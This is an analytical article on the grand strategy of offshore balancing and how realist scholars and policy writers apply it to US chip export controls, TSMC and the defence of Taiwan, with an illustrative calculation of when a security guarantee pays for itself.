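# Offshore balancing in debates over US AI, chip and Taiwan policy

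## What offshore balancing proposes, and the case made for it by 2016

Offshore balancing is a grand strategy in which the United States would leave regional powers to contain one another, and would send its forces only when one state threatens to dominate a key region and its neighbours cannot stop it. Realist scholars of international relations developed the idea with armies, alliances and bases in mind. It matters to chip policy because factories in Taiwan, chiefly those of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), make most of the world's advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run the most capable AI systems. China claims Taiwan. Washington restricts sales of these chips to China through export controls, which are laws that ban the sale of listed goods and technology to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. Anyone who doubts that the United States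 should fight for Taiwan therefore has to say where the chips would then come from. Fear of Chinese dominance in Asia is also a reason to care how many chips China can buy.

### Layne's version and its realist roots

A grand strategy is a state's overall theory of how to make itself secure with the means it has. In *From Preponderance to Offshore Balancing*, the political scientist Christopher Layne (1997) described three steps in making one: determining which interests are vital, identifying the threats to them, and deciding how to use the state's political, military and economic resources to defend those interests. Layne had cast the United States as an "offshore balancer" in East Asia a year earlier, in *Less is More*, published in The National Interest, but the 1997 article set out the strategy at length.

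Layne argued against "preponderance", a name for US strategy since the late 1940s. In Layne's account, the United States had tried to keep any rival great power, even a friendly one, from emerging within its own sphere, and so preferred defending Germany and Japan to letting them defend themselves. Layne expected the cost to become unbearable as other powers grew. Layne proposed that the United States instead give up its military commitments in Europe, Japan and South Korea, spend 2 to 2.5 percent of national product on defence, and rely on nuclear deterrence, air power and above all the navy. China and Japan would then contain each other, and Washington would remain the "balancer of last resort" in case the local powers failed.

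In 1997, long before anyone trained AI systems on Taiwanese processors, Layne counted Taiwan among places "unimportant strategically" to the United States. He also doubted that the United States could deter a Chinese assault on the island a few decades later, because Beijing would care far more about the outcome than Washington would.

Two less noticed parts of the article are more relevant to the later chip debate. Layne argued that open trade helps rising competitors catch up, and he wanted a "neomercantilist" economic policy that puts national power ahead of free trade. He also thought nuclear weapons would probably keep the United States safe even if one state came to dominate Eurasia, but conceded that a revolution in military technology might weaken deterrence. If that happened, the distribution of resources among states would matter again as it had before 1945.

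Realists agree that states compete for security but disagree about how far the competition drives them. Offensive realists think great powers seek regional hegemony because it is the surest way to be safe. Defensive realists think such bids usually provoke resistance and fail, so states are often safer without them. John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago summarized the offensive theory in *Taiwan's Dire Straits* (The National Interest, 2014). He argued that no authority stands above states, every great power can hurt the others, and none can be certain what the others intend, especially in the future. A prudent state therefore wants as much relative power as it can get. It cannot rule the whole world, because projecting force across oceans onto the territory of other great powers is too hard. Its best option is to become a regional hegemon, as the United States has been in the Western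 Hemisphere since about 1900, and then to keep any other state from dominating another region.

Layne listed Mearsheimer as the leading offensive realist and Stephen Walt of Harvard among the leading defensive ones, but the two wrote the best-known case for offshore balancing together. Their difference mattered little in 2016 and became more important once Walt came to doubt that China could dominate Asia at all.

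### The 2016 procedure

In *The Case for Offshore Balancing*, published in Foreign Affairs during the presidential campaign, Mearsheimer and Walt (2016) argued against "liberal hegemony", their name for using American power to spread democracy and uphold a world order. They blamed it for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which by their figures cost $4 trillion to $6 trillion and killed nearly 7,000 American soldiers. They wanted the United States to stay dominant in the Western Hemisphere and prevent hegemons from arising in the few other regions that matter. Their aims do not include keeping the peace elsewhere or halting genocide, though they would permit an operation to halt a genocide where the need was clear and the mission feasible.

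Three regions count. Europe and Northeast Asia are centres of industrial power and home to the world's other great powers. A state that dominated either would have the wealth to build sophisticated weapons, send forces around the globe and perhaps outspend the United States in an arms race; it might even find allies in the Americas. The Persian Gulf matters for a narrower reason. It produced about 30 percent of the world's oil when Mearsheimer and Walt wrote, and a hegemon there could interfere with the supply. Everything then depends on whether one of these regions contains a potential hegemon, meaning a state that may become strong enough to dominate it:

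1. If there is none in sight, keep ground and air forces out of the region and a fairly small military at home.
2. If one appears, pass the buck. Buck-passing means leaving another state to bear the cost of containing a threat, and the neighbours have the greater interest in containing this one. Washington can send aid, promise support to allies in danger of conquest, and keep small contingents, intelligence posts or stored equipment nearby.
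3. If the neighbours cannot do it alone, send enough force to shift the balance. That may mean going in before a war, as in Western Europe during the Cold War, or after one has started, as in both world wars.
4. Once onshore, make the allies do as much of the work as possible, and leave as soon as the danger has passed.

In 2016, Mearsheimer and Walt applied this reasoning to three regions and reached a different answer for each. They saw no state able to dominate Europe, since Germany and Russia both faced shrinking populations, so they argued that American forces should come home and the Europeans should run NATO. They also thought no Gulf state could dominate its neighbours, so most American forces there should move back over the horizon. Asia was the only one of the three regions where they did not call for a pullback.

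Mearsheimer and Walt's favourite example is the Persian Gulf between 1968 and 1991. When Britain announced in 1968 that it would withdraw, Washington relied on the shah of Iran and the Saudi monarchy instead of replacing the British garrison. After the shah fell in 1979, the Carter administration began to build a Rapid Deployment Force, which could reach the Gulf quickly without being based there. The Reagan administration then helped Iraq in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, to keep Iran from winning control of the region. In 1990 Iraq seized Kuwait and endangered Saudi Arabia. The United States sent a large army ashore only then, and it restored the balance by smashing Iraq's forces. Under the strategy's fourth step, the army should then have gone home. The Clinton administration instead kept troops in Saudi Arabia to contain both Iran and Iraq, which Mearsheimer and Walt count as the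 start of the region's later disasters.

Hal Brands and Peter Feaver read the same history as a failure. In *Should America Retrench* (2016), an exchange with Mearsheimer and Walt in Foreign Affairs, they pointed out that the experiment had tied Washington to the shah, led it to overlook Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons, and ended in a war. They added that the United States could move so fast in 1990 only because it had bases and troops in Europe, which Mearsheimer and Walt would now withdraw. This last point is the most damaging, because it means the Gulf case was never a test of offshore balancing alone. It is less clear what the war itself proves. Neither side calculated whether twenty-two years with few troops in the region, followed by one short and successful campaign, were cheaper than a permanent garrison would have been.

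The two sides also disagreed about which episodes count as offshore balancing. Brands and Feaver called the Cold War garrisons in Europe and Japan the reverse of the strategy. Mearsheimer and Walt counted them as an example of its third step, since the local powers could not hold off the Soviet Union by themselves. They were right on their own definition, under which a deployment's consistency with the strategy depends on the threat that prompted it, not on the number of troops abroad. As a result, a very wide range of policies can be called offshore balancing. A month after the exchange, Walt (2016), in *Don't Knock Offshore Balancing Until You've Tried It*, rejected the claim that Barack Obama's policy in the Middle East had been offshore balancing, on the ground that Obama had not been trying to contain potential hegemons.

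The label fits still more loosely in wider debates about "restraint", a broad group of strategies that favour fewer American military commitments. Scholars often classify offshore balancing as a form of restraint, but some advocates of restraint would dismantle the major alliances, and someone can want fewer troops abroad without accepting any part of the procedure above.

### The exception for Asia

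Mearsheimer and Walt expected China to seek hegemony in Asia if its growth continued, and wanted the United States to make "a major effort" to prevent it. They would have preferred to leave this to China's neighbours, but doubted that would work, because China was likely to become much stronger than any of them and the distances between them make a coalition hard to form. The United States would have to coordinate them and perhaps contribute a great deal itself. "In Asia, the United States may indeed be the indispensable nation," they wrote, using a phrase they had mocked earlier in the article as a slogan of liberal hegemony. In their reply to Brands and Feaver, they said more bluntly that American forces should stay in Asia.

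Nineteen years earlier, Layne had recommended nearly the opposite for the same region. He wanted the United States to leave Japan and let it balance China, whereas Mearsheimer and Walt want the United States to stay and organise the balancing. Both call the result offshore balancing. They share much the same theory but disagree in their forecasts of whether China's neighbours are strong enough to balance it on their own. Anyone who cites offshore balancing in support of an Asia policy therefore has to say which forecast they accept.

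The 2016 article does not discuss Taiwan's defence or chips. Mearsheimer and Walt mention Taiwan once in their reply to Brands and Feaver, in a list of places where American and Chinese forces might clash. Any application of the article to TSMC or export controls is therefore an inference. "Stay in Asia" does not settle whether the United States should defend Taiwan, since American forces could hold a line that runs through Japan and the Philippines and leaves Taiwan outside it. Brands (2015), in *The Limits of Offshore Balancing*, a monograph for the US Army War College, noted that some supporters of the strategy wanted to end the ambiguous American commitment to Taiwan, even though most of them favoured keeping substantial naval and air forces in the region.

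Mearsheimer's 2014 National Interest essay gave reasons both for defending Taiwan and for giving it up. Taiwan's economic and military resources would strengthen whichever side held them, and the island works as "a giant aircraft carrier" off China's coast. Abandoning it would also alarm Japan and South Korea, which depend on American promises. But Mearsheimer thought the United States would become unable to defend Taiwan within a decade or so, because China is much closer to the island and an American president would hesitate to strike the Chinese mainland for fear of nuclear war. He also thought Taiwan more dangerous than any Cold War flashpoint, even Berlin, because Berlin was never sacred territory to the Soviet Union. The essay concluded that there was "a reasonable chance" American policymakers would eventually let Taiwan go.

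Part of that argument rests on credibility, which offshore balancers disagree about. Layne, citing work by the political scientist Jonathan Mercer, held that other states usually judge a country's resolve by what it has at stake in the current crisis rather than by how it behaved in earlier ones. If that is right, a US decision to give up Taiwan would give Japan little evidence about whether the United States would defend it, and the case for defending Taiwan has to rest on the island's own value.

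Two premises matter most when later writers extend the strategy to chips and AI. The first is that industrial centres matter because they produce power. Mearsheimer and Walt cared about Europe and Northeast Asia for their factories and wealth, which a hegemon could turn into weapons. If advanced chips are now a main ingredient of military and economic strength, Taiwan, which makes most of them, looks more like a vital interest than it did to Layne. It looks much less like one if the world could replace that output within a few years, or if a conqueror could not keep the factories running. The second premise, which must hold for waiting offshore to be safe, is that Washington would notice a bid for hegemony early enough to act. Mearsheimer and Walt argued that it would, because such a bid takes many years to build up.

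### The critics of 2015 and 2016

Brands had already challenged the warning-time premise in 2015, calling it "shakier than it seems". In April 1940 few observers thought Britain and France incapable of holding Germany, yet within six weeks the balance in Europe had collapsed. In the summer of 1990 American officials understood Saddam Hussein's plans for Kuwait too late to stop him, and for some days afterwards they could have done little to keep him out of Saudi Arabia. Brands and Feaver added Korea to these examples and argued that presidents usually see the need to intervene, or can assemble the political support for it, only after the balance has broken. Mearsheimer and Walt replied that the decision is easier under their strategy than under its rival, because they at least supply a test.

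This answer is not quite enough, because a clear test tells a president what to look for but doesn't ensure that it will be visible in time. But the examples also prove less than Brands wanted. Germany rearmed in plain view for years before 1940, so Mearsheimer and Walt's actual claim, that capacity grows slowly, held true even there. Everyone was surprised by how badly Germany's neighbours fought. An offshore balancer may be less likely to miss a rising power than to overrate the countries that are supposed to contain it.

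If the warning does come too late, the United States could face a major war and struggle to return its forces. Brands and Feaver estimate that the Second World War killed more than 400,000 Americans and cost the equivalent of $4.1 trillion, and that the Korean War killed some 36,000 and cost $320 billion. Frank Hoffman, a defence scholar, stressed in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Retreating Ashore* that an army cannot easily return once it has given up its ports, airfields and stores abroad. James Holmes of the Naval War College made a similar point in The National Interest's *Why Offshore Balancing Won't Work*, adding that a returning fleet would have to fight through missiles and other defences. The Strategist's *Offshore balancing, US retreat and strategic disorder* (2016), an Australian commentary, raised the possibility that new technology would make surface ships easier to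 sink and submarines easier to find, so that returning would get harder with every year away.

Mearsheimer and Walt did not deny that entering late can mean a big war, but they thought it was the better choice. They argued that the United States came out of both world wars stronger because it entered after the other great powers, which bore the worst of the fighting. They also did not believe that an American garrison would have deterred Hitler. Holmes replied that Hitler himself had admitted German troops would have had to retreat if France had marched into the Rhineland in 1936. With allies behind it, France might have stopped him then. Neither claim about the 1930s can be proved. The critics have better evidence on Korea. Mearsheimer and Walt cited the Korean War to show that American troops in East Asia do not keep the peace, but the United States had pulled its troops out of South Korea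 the year before the North invaded.

These risks have to be weighed against the savings, which Brands estimated at 16 to 29 percent of defence spending if a force costing 2.5 percent of GDP would be enough. Bringing troops home saves little by itself, because host countries pay part of the cost of keeping them there. Brands cited a Congressional Budget Office estimate that returning nearly all overseas Army forces to the United States would save less than $1.5 billion a year. Larger savings would require cutting forces that the United States would need if it had to return to a region late.

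Much of this criticism, though, does not apply to what the 2016 article proposed for Asia. Hoffman warned against withdrawal from East Asia, which Layne had urged but Mearsheimer and Walt had not. Holmes read Mearsheimer and Walt more carefully and welcomed their exception for China, but asked how forces based mainly in Japan would stop China from taking control of the South China Sea, far to the south. The article does not answer this, name bases or force levels for Asia, or specify which places the United States should fight for.

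Scholars also disagreed about whether allies would balance at all. Layne was confident that they would, because a state that wants to survive has every reason to resist a powerful neighbour, and great powers do not line up behind the strongest state. Brands thought that Asian governments resist Beijing because they expect American help, and that some would cut the best deal they could if that help receded. Hoffman agreed with Brands. Brands and Feaver cited Iraq as evidence that partners do more when Washington is committed. Its government came closest to meeting American hopes during the troop surge of 2007 to 2009 and did worst after the withdrawal. But a single fragile government facing an insurgency is poor evidence of how Japan would behave.

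Mearsheimer and Walt's evidence on the other side is no stronger. They noted that the United States had 46 percent of NATO's combined GDP but paid about 75 percent of its military spending, and took this as proof of free-riding. Hoffman objected that the American budget also pays for forces in Asia, the nuclear arsenal and the defence of the United States itself, so the comparison is weak evidence of who pays for Europe. Mearsheimer and Walt also conceded the main point in Asia, the region that matters most here, where they would keep American forces because they did not trust China's neighbours to manage alone. Their version is therefore open to a milder form of the free-riding objection, that the neighbours may do less than they could because the Americans are staying.

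The last dispute concerns nuclear weapons. American protection gives allies a reason not to build their own. Brands and Feaver recalled that South Korea showed interest in a bomb in the 1970s when Washington talked of withdrawing its troops, as did Taiwan when Washington drew closer to Beijing. The Strategist counted nearly 40 countries under American nuclear guarantees and guessed that six to ten of them might seek their own weapons if the United States adopted offshore balancing. Layne had accepted some of this as inevitable. Mearsheimer and Walt responded that liberal hegemony had a poor record on proliferation too. India and Pakistan had enlarged their arsenals, North Korea had got the bomb, and Iran had made progress towards it, in part because threats of regime change frighten governments into seeking one. They thought a few more nuclear states would be undesirable but tolerable, since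 the bomb does not turn weak countries into great powers.

The two sides were talking about different countries. None of the four that Mearsheimer and Walt named was under an American nuclear guarantee, so those cases don't show what Japan or South Korea would do if they lost theirs. Taiwan is the most awkward case. It began a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s and tried again in secret in the 1980s, and the United States shut it down both times. In a 2014 essay, Mearsheimer called that failure unfortunate for Taiwan, because it would have a much better chance of staying independent with a bomb. But he judged that it was now too late to try again, because Washington would object and China would probably attack before the weapons were ready.

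## How chips entered the argument, 2021 to 2024

Between 2021 and 2024, writers who shared most of the realist premises reached opposite conclusions about Taiwan. John Mearsheimer wanted the United States to contain China militarily, keep it from taking control of Taiwan and stay ahead of it in strategic technologies such as AI. Christopher McCallion, a fellow at Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours restraint, argued in a paper that the island's chips were no reason to fight for it. The term "offshore balancing" appears in neither McCallion's paper nor the 2021 essay in which Mearsheimer set out his view of the rivalry with China.

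### Mearsheimer on technology and Taiwan

In his Foreign Affairs essay *The Inevitable Rivalry*, Mearsheimer (2021) argued that the United States had helped create its most dangerous competitor. Population and wealth are the main ingredients of military power. China already had the population in 1990, and American trade and investment helped it acquire the wealth. By 2021 it had four times as many people as the United States and was about 70 percent as wealthy. At its peak in the 1970s, the Soviet Union had only slightly more people than the United States and was not quite 60 percent as wealthy. If Chinese income per head reached half the American level by 2050, China's economy would be 1.8 times the size of America's.

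Mearsheimer thought Washington should have slowed this growth while it could, by offering China harsher trade terms, keeping it out of the World Trade Organization and strictly controlling exports of sophisticated technology. He also thought it should have spent heavily on research and discouraged manufacturers from moving abroad. In this theory, a measure that hurts both countries can still be worth taking, because what matters is the gap between them. Export controls would have worked best in the 1990s and early 2000s, when Chinese companies mostly copied Western technology. Even then they would only have delayed China's rise, but he thought a long delay would have left China too weak to seek regional hegemony.

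9DASHLINE's *Shaping China's ambitions*, a reply to the essay, objected that few people in the 1990s saw China as an imminent threat, so Washington would have had to impose enormous costs based on a forecast. The objection is fair, and it points to a gap in the procedure Mearsheimer and Walt proposed in 2016, which told the United States to hold its troops back until a potential hegemon appears. Technology controls are most effective before that point, while the target still depends on imports. A government that waits for clear evidence of a bid for hegemony may find that its controls have lost most of their effect.

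Mearsheimer's 2021 essay does not mention chips or AI. In a February 2022 interview with Nikkei Asia, according to Taiwan News, he named AI, quantum computing and 5G networks as the main battlegrounds for dominance, though he said it was too late to meaningfully contain China's economic growth. He judged economic measures against China by asking "Who gets hurt more?" and thought the United States should accept a little damage to its own economy if it could seriously damage China's. Militarily, he wanted to stop China from taking Taiwan or extending its control in the South and East China Seas. The 2021 essay had already called for formidable conventional forces in East Asia, which fits the exception for Asia that he and Walt made in 2016.

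John Mearsheimer did not expect AI to end the US-China rivalry. He compared AI with nuclear weapons in *John Mearsheimer says he hopes future China-US ties could prove him wrong* (Liu, Zhao and Yang, 2024), an interview for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Both technologies can change how states compete for security, but states compete because there is no authority above them, and neither technology creates one.

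Mearsheimer had become less ambivalent about Taiwan than he was in his 2014 essay. He told UnHerd, a British magazine, that he would support an American military defence of Taiwan against a Chinese invasion. He told Global Times that giving up on Taiwan's defence would have "negative strategic consequences". He has not explained how he reconciles this with his earlier forecast that the United States would soon be unable to defend the island. His reasons are the same as in 2014 and concern Taiwan's place in the contest with China rather than its factories. In Oxford Political Review's *This is an issue that makes me very nervous* (2023), he said the United States was committed to Taiwan because of the island's strategic importance in dealing with the Chinese threat. That argument for defending Taiwan would still apply if TSMC moved all its factories to Arizona.

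### The export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Department of Commerce adopted a policy much like the one Mearsheimer thought it should have adopted thirty years earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes controls at several points in the supply chain:

- Sellers needed a licence to export certain advanced computing chips, and computers containing them, to China. The rules also covered some chips that factories outside the United States produced.
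- Exporters needed a licence for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers.
- Suppliers needed a licence to equip Chinese factories that made chips above a set level of sophistication. For logic chips, which do the calculating, the threshold was the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or anything newer, if the chips used non-planar transistors. There were separate thresholds for two kinds of memory chip.
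- American citizens and companies could not help such factories develop or produce chips without a licence.
- Exporters also needed a licence for items that China could use to build chipmaking machines of its own.

The bureau would refuse licences by default for factories owned by Chinese companies and decide case by case for those owned by multinationals.

The bureau justified the rules by citing weapons of mass destruction, military planning, autonomous weapons and surveillance of Chinese citizens. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) noted that officials also tied the controls to a September speech by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, on the need to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". This wider aim is closer to Mearsheimer's because it concerns relative power, which the United States can gain by slowing China as well as by improving its own technology, though officials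 did not necessarily take the idea from him.

It is harder to say whether the controls pass his "Who gets hurt more?" test. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS after a further tightening in March 2025, found losses on both sides. Prices of some devices rose sharply in China and its chip companies cut jobs, but American and allied companies lost revenue that would have paid for research. Chinese buyers also evaded the controls. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to trick TSMC into making two million chiplets, the components of its AI processors. Chipmaking machines are much harder to smuggle than chips because they are heavy, few in number and need constant maintenance. CSIS thought the controls had pushed China into an all-out effort to do without Western suppliers, and judged them a short-term measure at best.

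Mearsheimer had come to a similar view by October 2024. Meng, Xu-Pan and Ge (2024) reported in *Mearsheimer*, a brief interview piece for the state-owned China Daily, that he thought the United States could hinder China's chip industry in the short term but that Chinese talent would catch up in the long run. The headline attributed a stronger claim to him, that the United States could "no longer hinder" China's technological development. The milder version is consistent with the 2021 essay, in which controls only delay China's progress.

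### The silicon shield

The silicon shield is the idea that the world's need for Taiwanese chips deters a Chinese attack or guarantees American help. The journalist Craig Addison put it forward in a newspaper article, *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000), and then in a 2001 book. Taiwan was then the third-largest producer of information technology hardware. Addison reasoned that an attack would cut off companies such as IBM and Dell from their suppliers and wipe trillions of dollars off stock markets, which made American intervention "highly probable". He argued that China's leaders would know this and hold back. He compared Taiwan with Kuwait, which he thought the United States had defended in 1991 mainly for its oil.

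China's own dependence on the chips entered the argument later. McKinney (2024) pointed out in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* that by 2021 both China and the United States relied on Taiwan. In 2022, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, described his company's importance to the Chinese economy as a deterrent (Taipei Times, 2022). By then, the pandemic chip shortage had made the idea familiar well beyond the industry.

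Addison's comparison of Taiwan with Kuwait suggests how offshore balancing could apply to Taiwan. Mearsheimer and Walt counted the Persian Gulf as a key region because of its oil, and Taiwan could qualify on the same ground if chips matter as much as oil does. However, a government with enough money and patience can build chip factories elsewhere, which it can't do with oil fields.

Christopher Vassallo drew that conclusion in The National Interest's *The 'Silicon Shield' Is a Danger to Taiwan and America*, published in May 2022. He thought the shield encouraged Taiwan to neglect its own defences because it believed its customers would rescue it. If Beijing wanted the island more than the chips, Taiwan would face an attack with too few weapons, and the United States might intervene too weakly to save it. Vassallo wanted Washington to build up American chipmaking partly to frighten Taiwan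 into arming itself. The Bulwark's *The CHIPS Act Is Popular, Bipartisan, and a Bad Idea*, by contrast, opposed the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. It argued that relocating chipmaking makes an attack on Taiwan more likely, and that the United States should "double down on Taiwan" instead.

### McCallion's case against fighting for chips

*Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (McCallion 2022) was published on 5 October, two days before the new export controls. McCallion was answering people who thought chips made Taiwan's defence more urgent. One was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence and vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Work believed the United States was two generations ahead of China in hardware such as chips. In March 2021, he warned that "we're 110 miles away" from falling two generations behind,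 because China might absorb Taiwan (remark available online from the consulting firm WestExec).

McCallion replied that China would capture factories it could not run. Fighting might damage them, and many of their engineers would leave or refuse to work. Even undamaged factories would soon need machines, parts and materials from abroad. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. An industry study that McCallion cited found at least 50 points in the supply chain where one region dominates, most of them in the United States or allied countries. The US and allied governments could stop deliveries after an invasion, and China had few substitutes of its own. Its government had wanted Chinese firms to make 40 percent of the chips used in the country by 2020, but they made 5.9 percent.

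McCallion's argument was a strong answer to Work in 2022. It depends on the allies holding together and on China continuing to need their machines. The October controls at first reinforced that need by keeping chipmaking equipment out of China, but if CSIS is right about how China responded, they may also shorten how long it lasts. The argument also covers only what China would gain. The United States and its allies would lose the factories whether or not China could run them.

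McCallion then argued that the silicon shield is a weak deterrent in either of two cases. If losing Taiwanese chips would be enough to deter Beijing, it will wait until it can make its own and attack then. If Beijing is willing to fight the United States for Taiwan, a chip shortage will not stop it. Like Layne in 1997, he thought China cared far more about the island than Washington did. In the first case, he concedes more than he seems to notice. If China waits until it can make its own chips, the shield will have deterred it for years, and McCallion wants to gain that time. In the second, he considers war and a chip shortage separately, although a government might accept either one and still be deterred by both together.

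McCallion was just as doubtful about deterrence by American forces. Most advocates of a build-up admitted that the United States could not yet defend Taiwan, and new forces would take years to arrive. In the meantime, he argued, Beijing might attack before its chances got worse. The danger is real in principle, but he offered no evidence that Chinese leaders think this way, and he called force their last resort. Mearsheimer, by contrast, expected strong forces to persuade Beijing that it could not win quickly.

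Even if deterrence could work, McCallion thought the stakes did not justify the risk, because a war would do far more harm than losing the chips. To gain time, he proposed that Washington avoid high-level official visits to Taiwan, major military build-ups in the western Pacific and any explicit promise to fight, while relocating chipmaking to the United States and to partners such as Japan, South Korea and Germany. He wanted to keep "strategic ambiguity" rather than abandon Taiwan. He thought this policy of leaving open whether the United States would intervene discouraged both a Chinese invasion and a Taiwanese declaration of independence.

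McCallion also cited Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, who saw chips as a reason to defend Taiwan. Matheny had made his case in The Atlantic two days earlier, in an article available as Newsfile's *The U.S. Has a Microchip Problem. Safeguarding Taiwan Is the Solution*. He feared that China would control the factories and ration chips to the United States, or that a war would destroy them and set off an economic crisis on the scale of the Great Depression. He did not want to rely on American forces, since the factories near the coast could be in ruins before the troops arrived, or on relocating the factories, which he thought would take several decades of spending at the level of the new subsidy law. He preferred to arm Taiwan with large numbers of cheap weapons such as sea mines, drones and anti-tank missiles. This would cost about a tenth of the law's $53 billion and could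 yield results within a couple of years.

McCallion and Matheny agreed more than McCallion's citation suggests, and Matheny's plan is the closer of the two to the buck-passing that Mearsheimer and Walt recommended in 2016. McCallion's warning about build-ups concerns American forces, and it is not obvious that a few thousand mines in Taiwanese hands would alarm Beijing as much. They disagreed mainly about timing. McCallion's plan works only if relocation succeeds before China attacks, and if Matheny was right that relocation would take decades, China would have to refrain from attacking for that long.

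### What a guarantee would have to achieve

The industry study that McCallion cited estimated that a year without Taiwan's foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, would cost the world's electronic device makers $490 billion in revenue. If the loss were permanent, replacing the foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. McCallion also cited a 2016 RAND study, which estimated that a year of severe war with China would cut US GDP by 5 to 10 percent and China's by 25 to 35 percent.

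These figures alone do not settle whether to promise Taiwan protection, because the point of a promise is to make an attack less likely. A simple calculation brings the probabilities in. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that after an attack the United States either has no guarantee to honour and loses the chips, or has one and fights for a year. The guarantee then lowers the expected loss only if

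(chance of attack with the guarantee) ÷ (chance without it) < (cost of losing the chips) ÷ (cost of the war).

The US economy was worth about $23 trillion at the time, so 5 to 10 percent of it is $1.15 trillion to $2.3 trillion. The $490 billion is 43 percent of the lower figure and 21 percent of the higher. A guarantee would therefore have to cut the chance of an attack by at least 57 percent to pay for itself, or by 79 percent if the war cost as much as RAND's upper estimate. If the chance of an attack over some period were 20 percent without a guarantee, it would have to fall below 8.5 percent, or below 4.3 percent at the upper estimate. A war would probably stop the chip supply too, and adding that loss to its cost raises the required cuts to 70 and 82 percent.

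Revenue, however, includes what a company pays its suppliers, so the same dollar can be counted several times, whereas GDP counts only the value that each producer adds. The $490 billion is also a worldwide figure, and Americans would bear only part of it. Both differences inflate the chips' apparent value to the United States, but the figure also leaves out losses to businesses that use the devices, any fall in the stock market and every year after the first.

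Later estimates gave both losses as shares of GDP. Bloomberg Economics (2026) calculated that a year-long Chinese blockade of Taiwan would reduce US GDP by 3.2 percent, and a war between the United States and China by 6.6 percent, including the effect of lost chips. Using those figures, a guarantee would have to cut the chance of an attack by about 52 percent to break even. The two scenarios only roughly match the two losses, because the blockade estimate includes the effect of new tariffs and a blockade need not end in conquest.

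A much higher estimate of the chip loss comes from a 2022 study that the consulting firm McKinsey prepared for the American chip industry. The study stayed confidential for years. *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, Mickle's 2026 article in The New York Times, reported its finding that losing Taiwan's chips would cut US output by 11 percent, or $2.5 trillion, which is more than RAND's upper estimate for a war. If a war costs RAND's 5 to 10 percent in addition to the chip loss, the required cut falls to between 31 and 48 percent.

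| Figures used | Loss if the US stays out | Loss if the US fights | Cut in the chance of attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCallion, war cost alone | $490 billion | $1.15–2.3 trillion | 57–79% |
| McCallion, chip loss added to the war | $490 billion | $1.64–2.79 trillion | 70–82% |
| Bloomberg Economics, blockade and war | 3.2% of GDP | 6.6% of GDP | 52% |
| McKinsey's chip loss, from Mickle, plus RAND's war cost | 11% of GDP | 16–21% of GDP | 31–48% |

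McCallion had called a war "exponentially costlier" than the loss of the chips, which is hard to defend on economic grounds given the McKinsey figure. His narrower point, that fighting would not save the chips, is stronger, and it means a guarantee has economic value only if it prevents some attacks. These figures leave out deaths and the risk of nuclear war, which would raise the number of attacks a guarantee must prevent to be worthwhile. They also leave out the military value that Mearsheimer sees in Taiwan, which would lower that number. If McCallion is right that a firmer American commitment would make an attack more likely, no estimate of the chips' value can justify that commitment.

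## The dispute from 2025 over whether AI could make China dominant in Asia

Under offshore balancing, the case for sending troops depends on whether China could dominate Asia. Losing Taiwan's chips would be very expensive, but that alone is not a sufficient reason. In 2016 Mearsheimer and Walt expected China to try to dominate Asia if it kept growing. By 2025 Walt doubted that China would succeed, while several writers on AI were warning that the technology could give one country a decisive lead over all others.

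### Walt's doubts about Chinese hegemony

In the Quincy Institute's *Stop Worrying About Chinese Hegemony in Asia* (2023), Walt counted himself among the realists who had warned that China might come to dominate the region. Walt (2025) revised that earlier view in *Hedging on Hegemony*, an article in *International Security*, which argued that a Chinese bid for hegemony would probably fail, that Beijing would be unwise to attempt one, and that Washington could therefore respond calmly.

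He agrees with offensive realists that a regional hegemon is safer than other states because it need not fear attack from its neighbors, is harder to blockade, and can send forces elsewhere more easily. He rejects their conclusion that a strong state should therefore try to become one. On The International Security Podcast's *The Realist Debate over How to Respond to China* (2025), he listed the states that had tried, all of which failed: France under Louis XIV and again under Napoleon, Germany twice, and Japan in the 1930s and 1940s. France lost a million soldiers in Napoleon's wars, Germany was divided for four decades, and Japan lost several million people and suffered two atomic bombings. A state that wants safety above all has little reason to take that risk.

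Walt attributes the failures to balancing and nationalism. When a powerful state also looks threatening, other states combine against it despite their quarrels. Nationalism strengthens their resistance and makes conquest less profitable because occupied peoples fight back. Walt gives less weight to the difficulty of sending armies across oceans, which Mearsheimer uses to explain why no state can rule the whole world. The United States crossed both oceans in the Second World War, and Walt thinks coalitions rather than oceans defeated the earlier bids for dominance.

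The United States is the one exception, and Walt thinks it succeeded under nearly perfect conditions. Europe's great powers were far away and busy with one another. Native peoples suffered from imported diseases and struggled to coordinate. The country grew slowly and tried to reassure Europe, and after the War of 1812 it fought no great power for the rest of its rise. Walt would advise Xi Jinping to copy this gradual approach, but doubts that it would work now. China's neighbours can observe its forces, exercises and territorial claims, and they are already arming and forming closer ties. Some could also build nuclear weapons.

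This history supports Walt's theory but is less reassuring for Americans. The United States fought in the coalitions that defeated Germany twice and Japan once, so it suffered from those bids for dominance too. Walt also counts the United States among the balancing powers in his forecast for Asia. His reasons for optimism included its large military presence and the agreement it had brokered between Japan and South Korea. If the United States brought its forces home because of this forecast, it would remove part of the forecast's basis.

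Walt himself does not use it that way. He wants the United States to remain able to meet a major Chinese military challenge in Asia, coordinate its allies and press them to do more. He also wants it to avoid actions that could frighten Beijing into a preventive war, such as calling for an end to Communist Party rule. He wants the two governments to agree on things they will not do to each other, bargain over matters such as trade, and otherwise act independently to protect their interests. That includes supporting allies, but neither government should do more than this protection requires or aim to weaken the other.

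His advice on troops has therefore barely changed since 2016, though his forecast has changed more. He still recognises that China's neighbours are weak and scattered, but he now thinks they are willing to balance against China and that American help makes the coalition strong enough.

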